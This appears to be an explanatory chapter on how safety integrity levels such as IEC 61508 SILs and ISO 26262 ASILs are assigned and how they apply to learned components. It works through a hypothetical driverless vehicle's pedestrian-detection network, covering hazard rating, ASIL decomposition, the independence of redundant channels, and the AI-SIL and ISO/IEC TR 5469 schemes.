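# Safety Assurance Levels for Machine Learning

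## Integrity levels and what makes a learned component different

Safety-critical systems, such as aircraft controls, reactor shutdown systems, railway signals and car brakes, can injure people, damage property or harm the environment if they fail. No design eliminates risk entirely, so engineers estimate how bad each possible harm would be and how often it might happen, and they improve the design until the remaining risk is one that society will accept. Along the way, they identify which parts of the system carry the most risk and assign assurance levels, which are risk-based grades that set how rigorously they must develop and check each part. Cars use Automotive Safety Integrity Levels, from ASIL A up to ASIL D, and the general industrial standard uses Safety Integrity Levels, from SIL 1 up to SIL 4.

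Engineers devised both scales for hardware and for software that people write line by line. Vehicles now also contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from written rules, and it is not obvious what a grade means when someone attaches it to one of these. (Assurance levels are unrelated to the "AI Safety Levels" of some AI developers: the first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, modelled those loosely on US biosafety levels for dangerous biological materials, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4, keeps the term only for the protections around models that already exist.)

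### Why engineers grade risk

The risk society will accept is usually called tolerable risk, and it depends on the context. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that the tolerable risk for the same aircraft differs between commercial and military service, and that the Wright brothers accepted dangers no airline passenger would accept now. Commercial jets in 2022 had a very low but nonzero fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before expecting a fatal accident.

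Designers grade safety requirements because meeting them takes time and money. A team that inspected a car's radio code as closely as its brake code would have less time left for the brakes. Designers therefore divide the overall target among subsystems and components, and set stricter requirements for those on which more depends. The National Academies suggest, for example, that traffic lights at a junction could require SIL 1 and the flight controls of a fly-by-wire aircraft SIL 4. A higher level typically brings more redundancy, more rigorous testing and tighter limits on the design.

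Suppose that a pressure vessel in a process plant would burst and kill someone about once in 50 years if it had no protective system, and that the tolerable frequency is once in 25,000 years. The protective system then has to cut the risk by a factor of 500. The target rises by one SIL for each further tenfold reduction required, and a factor of 500 falls in SIL 2. If the required reduction is too large even for SIL 4, the plant needs an additional safeguard, such as a mechanical relief valve.

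### A rate of failure, or a way of working

In that example, the level sets a tolerable rate of dangerous failure for the protective system. A level can also specify which reviews the developers must hold, which tests they must run, how they must document the design, and how independent the checkers must be. People who say "this is a SIL 3 system" often do not say whether they mean the failure rate or the required rigour of the development process.

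IEC 61508, the general standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, attaches both meanings to a SIL. Its first edition came out in parts between 1998 and 2000, and a second followed in 2010. To claim a given SIL for a safety function (the protective action itself, such as shutting a valve when pressure rises), the developer has to satisfy three kinds of requirement:

- The probability of dangerous failure has to stay within the numerical band for that SIL.
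- The hardware has to have at least a minimum amount of redundancy.
- Every device in the chain has to show "systematic capability", which is a rating of the quality of its design process. The lowest-rated device caps the SIL of the whole function.

Software falls under the third heading. The standard tabulates techniques for avoiding and finding mistakes, and these techniques become more demanding as the SIL rises. For example, testers may have to exercise every branch of the code at one level and, at a higher level, show that each separate condition in a decision can change the outcome. The failure rate applies to the safety function as a whole. Strictly speaking, "this software is SIL 2" is therefore imprecise even under the standard that invented SILs, because software has no rate of dangerous failure until someone specifies what it controls and which of its failures are dangerous.

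ISO 26262 is the adaptation for road vehicles. Carmakers already had software guidelines, which the Motor Industry Software Reliability Association published in 1994, when ISO published the standard in 2011. ISO revised it in 2018. Analysts rate each hazard on three qualitative scales (how severe the injuries could be, how often the vehicle is in the relevant situation, and how easily someone could avoid the harm) and read the ASIL from a table. Hazards that score low enough are rated QM ("quality management"), which means ordinary quality control is enough. The technical requirements inherit the ASIL of the safety goal, and the software then inherits it from them.

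For software, an ASIL calls for a set of methods and desirable properties. For instance, the code should be free of division by zero and pointer errors, and developers should use techniques such as static analysis, in which a tool examines the code without running it. ISO 26262 doesn't specify how often ASIL D software may fail. It does set numerical targets for random hardware failures, which may be why people sometimes assume that software has one too. Suppliers' literature often sets ASIL D beside SIL 3, but the standard offers no conversion between the two scales, so it provides no basis for applying the SIL 3 failure rate to an ASIL D software requirement.

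### Why rigour stands in for a rate

The number is left out because systematic failures differ from random ones. A random hardware failure happens when a part wears out or breaks, such as when a capacitor dries out or a solder joint cracks. Nobody can predict which part will fail or when, but a manufacturer with a hundred thousand of them in use can count the failures and calculate a rate. Redundancy also helps, since two separate capacitors are unlikely to dry out in the same minute.

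Software does not wear out. Its failures are systematic, meaning that they result from mistakes in the specification, design or code and recur whenever the same conditions do. A second copy of the program gives no protection, because it contains the same mistakes. Counting past failures also helps little, since developers normally correct the faults they find, leaving the ones nobody has seen. How often such a fault causes a failure depends on how often its trigger occurs, which may differ between cities or seasons.

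Testing could in principle show whether a system meets its target failure rate, but the rates that safety functions need are too low for this to be practical. One dangerous failure in ten million hours is one failure in about 1,140 years of continuous running. The standards therefore rely on rigour instead. If mistakes cause the failures, practices that prevent and uncover mistakes should make failures less frequent, so the standards require more of these practices where the risk is higher.

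That assumption is reasonable but unproven, because the tables of techniques don't show what failure rate a given amount of reviewing and testing will achieve. The argument can also become circular, as when a developer follows the SIL 3 process, declares the system SIL 3, and then quotes the SIL 3 failure rate as though someone had measured it. The practice has remained respectable for conventional software because each technique has an understandable connection to the mistakes it is meant to catch. For example, a reviewer can compare a line of code with the requirement behind it and see whether the code meets it. Without a line of code and a requirement to compare, that connection needs a new argument.

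### A component that learns from examples

A hypothetical automated vehicle carries passengers through a city with no driver ready to take over. Its learned component is a neural network that processes each image from a forward-facing camera, draws a box around every pedestrian it detects, and gives each detection a confidence score. Conventional software tracks the boxes from one image to the next and decides whether to brake.

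Instead of writing rules for what a pedestrian looks like, the developers collected many street images, and people marked the pedestrians in them. These marks, called labels, are the answers the network learns from. During training, an algorithm shows the network an image, compares the network's boxes with the labels, and computes a "loss", a single number that grows with every missed person, wrong category and misplaced box. It then adjusts the network's internal numbers (there may be millions or billions) to reduce the loss slightly, and repeats this over the whole collection many times.

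The developers divide their images into three sets:

| Data | What the developers use it for |
|---|---|
| Training data | Adjusting the network's internal numbers |
| Validation data | Comparing versions of the network, choosing settings, deciding when to stop training |
| Test data | Estimating, at the end, how well the chosen network does on images that played no part in making it |

The third set has to stay out of reach until the end. If a team tries forty versions and keeps the one with the best validation score, part of that score is luck, in the way that the best of forty coin-tossers looks skilled. A team that peeks at the test data and goes back to adjust the network turns the test data into more validation data, and the final figure comes out too flattering. The same happens if near-identical images, such as neighbouring frames of one video, end up in both the training and the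 test set. (Safety engineers also use the word "validation", but for checking that a finished system meets the need it was built for. The two professions can talk past each other for some time before anyone notices.)

For the software that applies the brakes, by contrast, an engineer can start from a requirement, find the code that implements it, and check one against the other. For the network, the requirement itself is hard to write. "Detect pedestrians on the road" doesn't specify whether a person in a wheelchair, a child on a scooter or someone lying in the street counts, from what distance the network must detect them, or how much of the body can be hidden behind a parked van. The developers can and should settle these questions, but they cannot turn the answers into instructions. In practice, most of the specification is in the labelled images, including the parts nobody thought about.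 A reviewer also cannot tell from the finished network's internal numbers which kinds of pedestrian it has failed to learn.

Learned components also normally make some errors. Training rarely brings the loss to zero, and a network with zero loss on its training images may still get a new image wrong. The National Academies compare an error rate of 5 percent, which is considered excellent on ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled photographs, with the failure rates below 10⁻⁹ required of critical subsystems. They judge the gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone."

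The 5 percent error rate cannot be compared directly with the 10⁻⁹ figure. The 5 percent is a share of photographs. The 10⁻⁹ is given without a unit, and in IEC 61508 such a figure for a continuously operating function would mean dangerous failures per hour. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour, so a network that erred on 5 percent of them would get 5,400 wrong every hour. Most of these errors might do no harm if the tracking software keeps track of a pedestrian through a short gap, but missing the same pedestrian in every image for three seconds could be dangerous. The committee's practical advice that the rest of the system must tolerate considerable perceptual error still holds.

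The network's failures are not random like the capacitor's, although an error rate of this kind can make them look that way. After training, the internal numbers stay fixed, so the same image produces the same boxes. If the training data contained few people in dark raincoats at dusk, the network may miss such people every wet evening, in every vehicle of the fleet. This is a systematic failure by the definition above, with the mistake in the data rather than the code. The developers have a measured error rate, which they lack for conventional software, but it describes the mixture of images in the test set, and the actual rate changes with the weather.

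The techniques the standards prescribe against systematic failure do not obviously help with learned components. The National Academies find that this body of knowledge is "not generally compatible" with machine learning, because machine learning does not start from a specification. They add that many current safety standards do not directly address learned components, and that some forbid certain uses of them.

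### When nothing has broken

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, in which a part has broken or the system departs from its intended design. A vehicle can also cause harm without a malfunction, through a shortfall in specification or performance called a functional insufficiency. For example, the network may miss a pedestrian because low sun is shining into the camera, even though every component works as designed. A separate standard, ISO 21448 of 2022, covers these insufficiencies under the title "safety of the intended functionality". Developers who follow it search for situations in which the vehicle would be unsafe, remove or control the ones they find, and try to reduce the number they have not found. They set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, often as numbers, instead of assigning a letter grade.

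The same event can be both a systematic failure and a functional insufficiency. When a network misses people in dark raincoats, the failure is systematic because its cause recurs, and it is a functional insufficiency because nothing in the network is broken. An analyst who looks only for malfunctions will overlook this failure.

Whether a shortfall matters depends on where the vehicle drives. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the system is designed to work. The Society of Automotive Engineers' automation scale grades how much of the driving a vehicle does, not how rigorously it was developed. Vehicles at Level 4 on this scale drive themselves only inside such a domain, and the National Academies give daytime driving on dry freeways as an example. The vehicle in the running example has a wider and harder domain. It drives on city streets with limits of up to 50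 km/h, by day and under street lighting at night, in dry weather and rain, but not in snow or fog.

Engineers can describe that domain in a sentence, but it is much harder to establish whether the training data covers it. A learned component cannot be trusted on inputs outside the coverage of its training data, and coverage is hard to define because an image has so many pixel values that, compared pixel by pixel, every new image is far from all the others. Many projects also reuse images gathered for another purpose. The written domain may include "city streets in rain" when the only rain in the data is three hours of drizzle from a single city. Existing methods have difficulty detecting such a gap from within the network, so the network may report with high confidence that a street is empty when it is not.

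Two hazards follow for the example vehicle. In the first, the network misses a pedestrian, and the vehicle does not brake and hits the person. In the second, the network reports a pedestrian who is not there, perhaps mistaking a figure on a poster or a shadow across the crossing for one, and the vehicle brakes hard. A following car may then run into it, or a passenger may be thrown forward. Both are hazards of the vehicle rather than the network, which only draws boxes. Both can also have more ordinary causes, such as a failing memory chip or an error in the code that converts image positions into distances.

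Without changing the network, the developers can usually reduce one hazard by accepting more of the other. If they let the vehicle brake on low-confidence detections, it will miss fewer people but brake for more shadows, and requiring high confidence has the opposite effect. The vehicle has no human driver who might notice a pedestrian the camera missed, or press the accelerator when the car stops for a poster.

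## Rating the hazard and giving the component a level

Under ISO 26262, analysts rate the hazards of the whole vehicle, and the resulting level, given as a letter, passes down through the requirements to the pedestrian network. ISO (2018) places this rating step, called hazard analysis and risk assessment, in Part 3 of the standard, which covers the concept phase. Analysts do it before the design is settled, and they rate the vehicle as if it had no safety mechanisms.

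### From malfunction to hazardous event

The team first lists what the system should do and asks how each function could go wrong. One method checks every function against a fixed list of guidewords. For the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) studied a system that keeps a car in its lane. Their report, *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, used seven guidewords: loss of function, more than intended, less than intended, intermittent, incorrect direction, not requested, and locked. Across 24 functions they found 153 malfunctions, 113 of which could lead to a hazard. Many of these look the same from outside the car, so the study identified only five hazards.

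The guidewords apply fairly easily to the pedestrian network. "Loss of function" means the network draws no boxes, and "intermittent" means a box flickers on and off around a real person. "Locked" means the boxes stay frozen while the street changes. "Not requested" means the network draws a box around the figure on a poster. At the vehicle level, nearly all of these failures lead to one of the example's two hazards, a missed pedestrian or needless braking.

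In this vocabulary, a hazard is a potential source of injury to people. Damage to the car alone does not count, as *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) notes. The harm from a hazard depends on the situation. Failing to brake for pedestrians, for example, does no harm on an empty road. The team therefore rates each hazard together with an operating situation, a pair called a hazardous event. Becker and colleagues defined their situations by four speed ranges, six road types, whether the driver was manoeuvring, and whether pedestrians were present. They used 48 of the 96 possible combinations, since some, such as very high speed on a local street, do not occur.

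### Severity, exposure and controllability

Each hazardous event gets three ratings. The percentages below are the standard's guidance, and companies have some room to interpret them.

| Index | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable: at least 99 percent of people would avoid the harm |
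| 2 | Severe and life-threatening injuries, survival probable | Low: under 1 percent of operating time | Normally controllable: 90 to 99 percent would |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Medium: 1 to 10 percent | Difficult to control or uncontrollable: under 90 percent would |
| 4 | (no such class) | High: over 10 percent | (no such class) |

Severity is how badly the accident would hurt people. Analysts can rate it with the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which grades injuries from 0 to 6. An event is S3 if it carries more than a 10 percent chance of an injury graded 5 or 6, and S2 if it is not S3 but carries more than a 10 percent chance of an injury graded 3 or above. Because the rating depends on how likely each grade of injury is, a small chance of death does not by itself make an event S3.

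Exposure is how often the vehicle is in the situation where the failure would matter. It is easy to confuse with the probability of the failure, which is not part of any of the three ratings. Halving a network's miss rate does not change exposure, because there are as many pedestrians on the streets as before.

Analysts can estimate exposure by time or by frequency, and the choice matters for learned components. Measuring the share of operating time spent in a situation suits a part that might break at any moment. Counting how often the situation arises suits a fault that is already present and needs only that situation to trigger it, such as a network's failure to learn to recognise people in dark raincoats. By frequency, E4 is a situation met on almost every drive, E3 one met monthly or more often, and E2 one met a few times a year. If the vehicle passes someone in a dark raincoat for a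 few seconds on almost every evening trip, exposure could be E2 by time but E4 by frequency, and the E4 rating describes the danger better.

Controllability is whether the people involved could still avoid the harm by reacting in time. This usually means the driver, but the consultancy Kugler Maag points out that a pedestrian might jump out of the way. It also notes that the rating is based on an average person, whom the analysts have to define. The rating also depends on which of the car's systems still work. Becker and colleagues give the example of a car that moves sideways unexpectedly. This hazard may be rated lower if the brakes cause it and the driver can still steer than if the steering itself causes it.

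### Reading off the level

The analysts then look up the three ratings in a table.

| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
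| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

Nobody needs to memorise the table, because adding the three index numbers gives the level. A total of 10 is ASIL D, 9 is C, 8 is B, 7 is A, and anything lower is QM. This reproduces all 36 cells, but it doesn't work if any rating is zero. An event rated S0, E4 and C3 adds up to 7 but gets no ASIL, because nobody is hurt.

Adding works because the bands for exposure and controllability are roughly tenfold steps. Going from E4 to E3 means the situation is about ten times rarer, and going from C3 to C2 means far fewer people fail to escape. Each step lowers the level by one letter, much as each tenfold change in required risk reduction moves a SIL by one. The table also treats one class of injury severity as equivalent to one tenfold step, but this is a value judgement, not a calculation.

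Half the cells are QM and only one is D, so a fatal hazard can get a low level if the situation is rare or people can easily avoid the harm. Becker and colleagues warn that a low level does not mean the hazard itself is less severe.

### The example vehicle's two hazards

For the missed pedestrian, the team assumes the following. The vehicle travels at up to 50 km/h and does not brake before impact, so the chance of a critical injury exceeds 10 percent (S3). It drives only in the city, where people are on or beside the road for far more than a tenth of its operating time (E4). It has no driver, and although some pedestrians would jump clear, the team cannot claim that 90 percent would, because pedestrians include small children and people looking at their phones (C3).

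For the needless braking, the team assumes that when a passenger is thrown forward or a car runs into the back, the injuries are serious in more than a tenth of cases but rarely critical (S2). Someone is aboard or close behind for most of the vehicle's operating time (E4). Passengers can do nothing about the braking, and the team assumes that more than one following driver in ten would fail to stop in time (C3).

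| Hazardous event | S | E | C | Total | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle fails to brake for a pedestrian, no driver | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | ASIL D |
| The same, with an attentive driver | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 | ASIL C |
| Vehicle brakes hard for nobody, no driver | 2 | 4 | 3 | 9 | ASIL C |

The last C3 is the least well supported of these ratings. A team with good data on following distances might justify C2, which would lower the hazard to B. Such disagreements are normal in this work, which is why the assumptions belong in writing beside the ratings.

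The middle row shows how a driver affects the rating. With an attentive driver who would brake in at least 90 percent of such cases, the rating for a missed pedestrian falls from D to C, even though the network makes the same mistakes. The effect was larger for lane centring. Becker and colleagues rated four of their five hazards B with an engaged driver and D without one. The fifth, steering too far, was D in both cases.

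Becker and colleagues found no clear guidance in the standard on rating controllability for highly automated vehicles, some of which have no steering wheel or pedals. They adopted C3 for every vehicle at automation Levels 4 and 5. Shastry (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment in Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that the ASILs themselves need changing because controllability no longer applies. Using C3 throughout seems good enough for the example. It reduces the table to its last column, where only severity and exposure determine the ASIL, and it is cautious. But it ignores the difference between a pedestrian who cannot react and a following driver who often can.

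### How the level reaches the network

Once a hazard has a rating, the team writes a safety goal, a top-level requirement to prevent it. If several situations lead to the same hazard, the goal gets the highest letter given to any of them. The example vehicle has two goals. It must brake in time for pedestrians in its path (ASIL D), and it must not brake hard without cause (ASIL C).

The safety goal is still stated for the whole vehicle. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) describes how engineers refine this goal into functional requirements, then technical requirements, and finally requirements on particular hardware and software. All of these requirements inherit the goal's ASIL.

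For the missed pedestrian, the chain of requirements might start from the vehicle's stopping distance. At 50 km/h the vehicle covers 13.9 metres a second. Suppose it needs half a second to react and can slow by 5 metres per second every second on a wet road. Its stopping distance is then 13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9² ÷ (2 × 5), or about 26 metres. The functional requirement is that the vehicle must detect a pedestrian in its path while it is still at least that far away. The technical requirement adds a margin, so the camera chain must report the pedestrian from 30 metres away. The network must therefore draw a box around every pedestrian in the path who is visible within 30 metres, which is an ASIL D requirement. It also inherits an ASIL C requirement not to draw boxes around posters. Since the network is one piece of software, its developers have to work to ASIL D.

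A reviewer can check each requirement against the one above it at every step except the last. Salay and Czarnecki observe that ISO 26262 assumes this check is possible at every step, with every safety requirement completely specified. The network's requirement is incomplete, but the network still receives the D rating.

The D rating also does not cover every way the network can fail, because ISO's description of Part 3 excludes the nominal performance of electronic systems. A memory fault that erases the boxes falls under the ASIL, while low sun that makes a working network miss the pedestrian falls under ISO 21448 and its acceptance criteria, as *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems* (Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) explains. The harm to the pedestrian is the same, so a sensible team analyses the hazard once and records both kinds of cause against it.

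### Splitting the level between two channels

Developing a neural network to ASIL D is difficult, so teams look for ways to avoid it. One way is ASIL decomposition, described in Part 9 of the standard, which covers this kind of tailoring and the analysis of dependent failures (ISO, 2018). If two independent channels can each meet the safety goal alone, the engineers may give each channel a lower level than the goal has.

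| Level of the goal | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| D | C(D) and A(D); B(D) and B(D); D(D) and QM(D) |
| C | B(C) and A(C); C(C) and QM(C) |
| B | A(B) and A(B); B(B) and QM(B) |
| A | A(A) and QM(A) |

If QM counts as 0 and A to D count as 1 to 4, the levels in every split add up to the original level. The letter in brackets shows the original level, and engineers must still integrate the two channels and show that they are independent at that level. The part that combines the two outputs also stays at D because both channels depend on it.

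Suppose the example's developers add a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, with its own software for finding obstacles. Either the camera network or the lidar channel can then make the vehicle brake. If the developers choose the split B(D) and B(D), both must meet the same level. If they choose D(D) and QM(D), the lidar channel must meet the full requirements of level D, and the network needs only ordinary quality control.

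The second arrangement is attractive when one channel is learned, particularly if the other runs on conventional code that reviewers can read. But the lidar channel must then satisfy the goal without the network. It must find the child and the person in the wheelchair at 30 metres, in the rain, to ASIL D. If it can't, the team still has to solve the problem of assuring the network.

The split also applies to only one safety goal at a time. Both channels have to fail for the vehicle to miss a pedestrian, but either one can trigger needless braking by itself. The channels are redundant only for the first goal, so each inherits the full ASIL C for needless braking, and a network that the team had hoped to develop at B has to be developed at C. If both channels had to agree before the vehicle braked, either one could cause a missed pedestrian by itself, and that goal would return to ASIL D in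 each channel.

### Independence between channels that learned from similar data

All of this depends on the channels being independent. If they are not, each redundant requirement keeps the original ASIL, according to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019). The team would then have to develop two ASIL D channels instead of one.

Engineers check independence with a dependent failure analysis (DFA). They look for a single cause that could disable both channels, such as a shared power supply, and for failures that spread from one channel to the other. An earlier abstract of the same paper, *Extension and Application of ASIL-Decomposition and related DFA for AD systems* (2019), traces the processing chains from camera, radar and lidar to the decision algorithms, and extends the analysis to performance shortcomings that occur when nothing has broken.

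Learned components need that extension because two networks on separate chips, with separate power and separate code, can still share a cause of failure that doesn't appear on a wiring diagram. For example, their training images might come from the same streets and include hardly any wheelchairs, both groups of labellers might have been told to skip people who are mostly hidden, or both teams might have started from the same publicly available network.

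Training two networks on separate data does not make their errors independent. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, trained pairs of networks to classify small images, making the pairs increasingly different in training data, architecture and starting values. Even for the most different networks, the correlation between their errors was close to 0.60, where 0 would mean no linear relation and 1 would mean that they always failed together. A likely reason is that some images, such as blurred or ambiguous ones, are hard for both networks. A special training objective could force the average correlation down to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. Giving the networks different views of the same object reduced the correlation more efficiently, though still not enough to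 deliver the full benefit of independent channels.

These were simple academic image collections, and the "different sensors" were flat projections of three-dimensional handwritten digits, so the exact figure is weak evidence about pedestrians at night. But the experiment does undermine the assumption that two separately trained networks are independent unless someone proves otherwise. A team that claims independence has to demonstrate it. For the example vehicle, the team would need to run both channels on the same labelled scenes, count how often they miss the same person, and break that count down by conditions such as darkness, rain and partial occlusion. It would also need to trace where each channel's data and labels came from. A lidar is more likely than a second camera to fail independently of the first camera, because it supplies its own light and is unaffected by the colour of a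 raincoat, although heavy rain can still degrade both sensors.

### Where ratings go wrong

An assessor who receives a finished analysis can start by checking the list of situations, because describing them too narrowly lowers the rating. Suppose the example's team replaces "city driving with pedestrians nearby" with "a pedestrian in dark clothing steps out from behind a parked van, at night, in the rain". That might take up half a percent of operating time, which gives E2, a total of 8 and ASIL B. If the team writes a hundred such descriptions, each rated B or lower, it will report B as the worst case for the missed pedestrian, even though the car and the streets have not changed. Adding more detail to each description could lower the rating to A.

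The remedy is to merge all situations in which the same hazard leads to similar harm and rate the exposure of the whole group. Here that restores E4 and ASIL D. The long list may still help in deciding which images to collect. Vague wording makes the problem harder to spot. Kemmann argues in a dissertation on hazard analysis that descriptions in ordinary prose make it hard to estimate the likelihood of situations consistently.

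Some reductions in exposure are legitimate. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) suggests limiting automated vehicles to sunny, dry regions so that they rarely encounter snow. This works if the vehicles stay there, but the analysts must recalculate the shares for the remaining driving. Ruling out snow and fog does not lower the example's ASIL D rating, because the remaining streets are full of people.

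Johansson and Sanfridson doubt that careful grouping can make the method work for automated driving. They argue that the number of relevant situations may be vast, and that the vehicle's own decisions alter the exposure being rated. For example, a vehicle that slows down near schools changes how often it meets a child at 50 km/h. They propose limiting how frequently each class of harm may occur, instead of assigning a letter to each situation. Their objection is serious enough that a team that keeps the letters should at least record which driving behaviour its exposure figures assume, and revise those figures when the behaviour changes.

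The assessor should check the controllability rating next, especially where a human supervises the vehicle. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which distracted drivers took about 0.7 seconds to begin steering after a warning, and others in which drivers took around 10 seconds to refocus on the road. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 10 metres in 0.7 seconds and about 140 metres in 10 seconds. Those drivers were warned, but a network that misses a pedestrian gives no warning because it has detected nothing. A C2 rating for a "supervising" driver, or for a remote operator watching a delayed video feed, therefore needs measurements of people in that role. The assessor should also check that the team has not counted a backup system twice, once to lower the controllability rating and again to split the ASIL.

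In a D(D) and QM(D) split, many monitors check the network's output for boxes that have an implausible size, jump across the street between frames, or come with low confidence. These checks can catch a bad box but not a pedestrian who never got one, which is the failure that led to the D rating. To catch that failure, a monitor has to detect the pedestrian itself, and if it uses the same camera or learned from the same images, it may also miss the pedestrian because of the low sun and the dark raincoat. The quickest test is to run the monitor on scenes in which the network missed someone and count how many of those people it finds.

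## Adjusting the level to the type of learned component

In the example vehicle, the software that applies the brakes and the network that detects pedestrians are both rated ASIL D, even though the network is far harder to check. The rating is based on the hazard, not on how hard the component is to check.

Learned components also differ in how easily they can be checked. A second network in the car might predict the braking distance from the speed, the load and the wetness of the road. Physics already gives an approximate answer, so an engineer can plot the predictions against the formula and look for places where they diverge. There is no formula for what a pedestrian looks like. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2023), the final draft of a technical report on functional safety, draws the same distinction. Developers can show that a model is compatible with the safety requirements if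 a known scientific relationship connects its inputs to its outputs, but will find this hard if there is none. Both networks could still be ASIL D, because an error in either could kill someone.

The difference matters because the level determines what work developers must do. According to *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which presents workshop results from the ExamAI project, the tables of techniques in IEC 61508 are insufficient for AI. One option is to write new tables for each kind of AI, but the new techniques for SIL 3 would then have to be as effective for a neural network as the existing ones are for written code. The paper argues that developers can hardly support such claims in practice. For instance, a SIL 4 function may fail only once in 10,000 to 100,000 demands, and nobody has the experience to say which training practices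 achieve that.

Railways avoid the problem by not using AI for such tasks. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of detecting obstacles on the track, and contrasts the 80 to 99 percent accuracy that AI models typically aim for with the SIL 4 limit of less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Like the ImageNet comparison, this one compares a share of cases with an hourly rate. Teams that do want to use a learned component need to account for how hard it is to assure, and several schemes now offer a way to do this.

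### AI-SIL: grading the complexity of the task

Diemert, Millet and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Integrity Levels for Artificial Intelligence*, proposed an additional grade, the AI-SIL, which depends on the complexity of the component's task as well as on the risk. Klüver, Greisbach and colleagues (2024), in *A requirements model for AI algorithms in functional safety-critical systems*, outline the method:

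1. The team divides the overall function into conventional parts and AI-based parts.
2. It takes the SIL already assigned to the AI-based part.
3. It assesses how complex the input is (the method's term is "entropy") and how complex the output is ("non-determinism").
4. It combines these two assessments with the SIL to get the AI-SIL, which sets the level of rigour for development and checking.

Entropy measures how unpredictable a signal is, usually in bits. A component that reads three temperatures, each as a 12-bit number, receives at most 36 bits at a time. At a million tests a second, a computer could try every possible input in less than a day. A colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, with 24 bits per pixel, can carry up to about 50 million bits. Real street images carry much less, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, but there are still far too many possible images to test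 them all.

"Non-determinism" is a confusing word for the pedestrian network, which, once trained, always draws the same boxes for the same image. A sensible reading is that more than one output can be correct. Two people labelling a woman with a pushchair may draw slightly different but acceptable boxes, so a tester can't simply compare the network's output with one right answer.

If the team takes ASIL D as the assigned level, the pedestrian network belongs at the demanding end of the scheme because its input is an image and its output can contain any number of boxes. The braking-distance network has the same ASIL but takes in three numbers and produces one, so it should need less additional rigour. This matches the intuition that it is easier to assure. However, D is already the highest automotive level, so any extra rigour for the pedestrian network has to come from extra techniques.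 The team still has to find out which techniques work, which is the problem the ExamAI paper raised.

Complexity is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. It is easy to tell whether a street image shows day or night and very hard to tell whether someone is standing in the vehicle's path, yet both tasks take the same input and produce a one-bit answer. A team that measured entropy by counting pixels would grade them alike. To distinguish them, it would have to count only the variation that matters to the question, such as clothing, posture, lighting and how much of the body is hidden. Deciding which variation matters takes judgement, and two teams could reasonably disagree. The best evidence for the adjustment would come from building many components at the same SIL with similar effort and checking whether those graded as more complex fail more often.

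### ISO/IEC TR 5469: grading the use and the technology

ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), the published version of the 2023 draft, takes a different approach, classifying AI by how developers use it and how far existing safety methods cover the technology. It presents this classification as an example. As a technical report, it gives information and guidance but doesn't set requirements.

The answer to the first question is a usage level. The illustrations in the last column apply the definitions to the example vehicle.

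| Usage level | Definition | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | AI inside the safety-related system, where it can make automated decisions | The pedestrian network triggers the brakes |
| A2 | AI inside the safety-related system, where it cannot make automated decisions | A network tells maintenance staff that the camera lens is dirty |
| B1 | AI used only during development, for a function that can make automated decisions | An AI tool sets thresholds in the conventional braking software |
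| B2 | AI used only during development, for a function that cannot make automated decisions | An AI tool helps to develop the dirty-lens warning |
| C | AI outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A network slows the vehicle near busy crossings, so that it needs emergency braking less often |
| D | AI outside the safety function and isolated from it | A network recommends music to passengers |

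For A1 to C, the scheme covers only components that finish learning before they go into use. It would exclude a pedestrian network that kept adjusting itself on the road because, according to the draft's introduction, the behaviour of such a component gradually moves away from what the developers tested.

The answer to the second question is a technology class. Developers can build and review Class I technology using existing functional safety standards. Those standards only partly cover Class II technology, but developers can identify additional requirements and methods to cover the rest. For Class III technology, developers can do neither, and the report states that no suitable set of properties and methods was known at the time of publication. The class makes no difference at usage level D, where existing concepts of risk reduction are enough because the AI cannot affect safety.

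The pedestrian network is clearly A1, but its class is less certain. ISO/IEC notes that a single component can contain elements of different classes. The C++ libraries that carry out a network's calculations can be Class I, because reviewers can check them like any other code. The deep learning model is more likely to be Class II or III.

In the example, the choice between Class II and Class III decides whether the project can go ahead. To justify Class II, the team would have to list the properties the network needs and name a method for achieving each one. These might include finding a half-hidden person at 30 metres and recognising when a scene is unlike anything in the training data. If the team has no credible method for the second property, the network is Class III, and TR 5469 offers no way to use it at A1. Because the team that wants to sell the vehicle also writes the list, an assessor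 should check each method on it as well as the final class.

KAN, a German body that deals with occupational safety in standards, criticized the scheme before publication. In *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, it objected that the usage levels ignore the system's actual risk. A floor-cleaning robot that brakes for people at walking pace would be A1, the same level as the example vehicle at 50 km/h. KAN also objected that the classes depend only on compliance with existing or future safety standards and not on any feature of the technology, even though the report was written because those standards had neglected AI.

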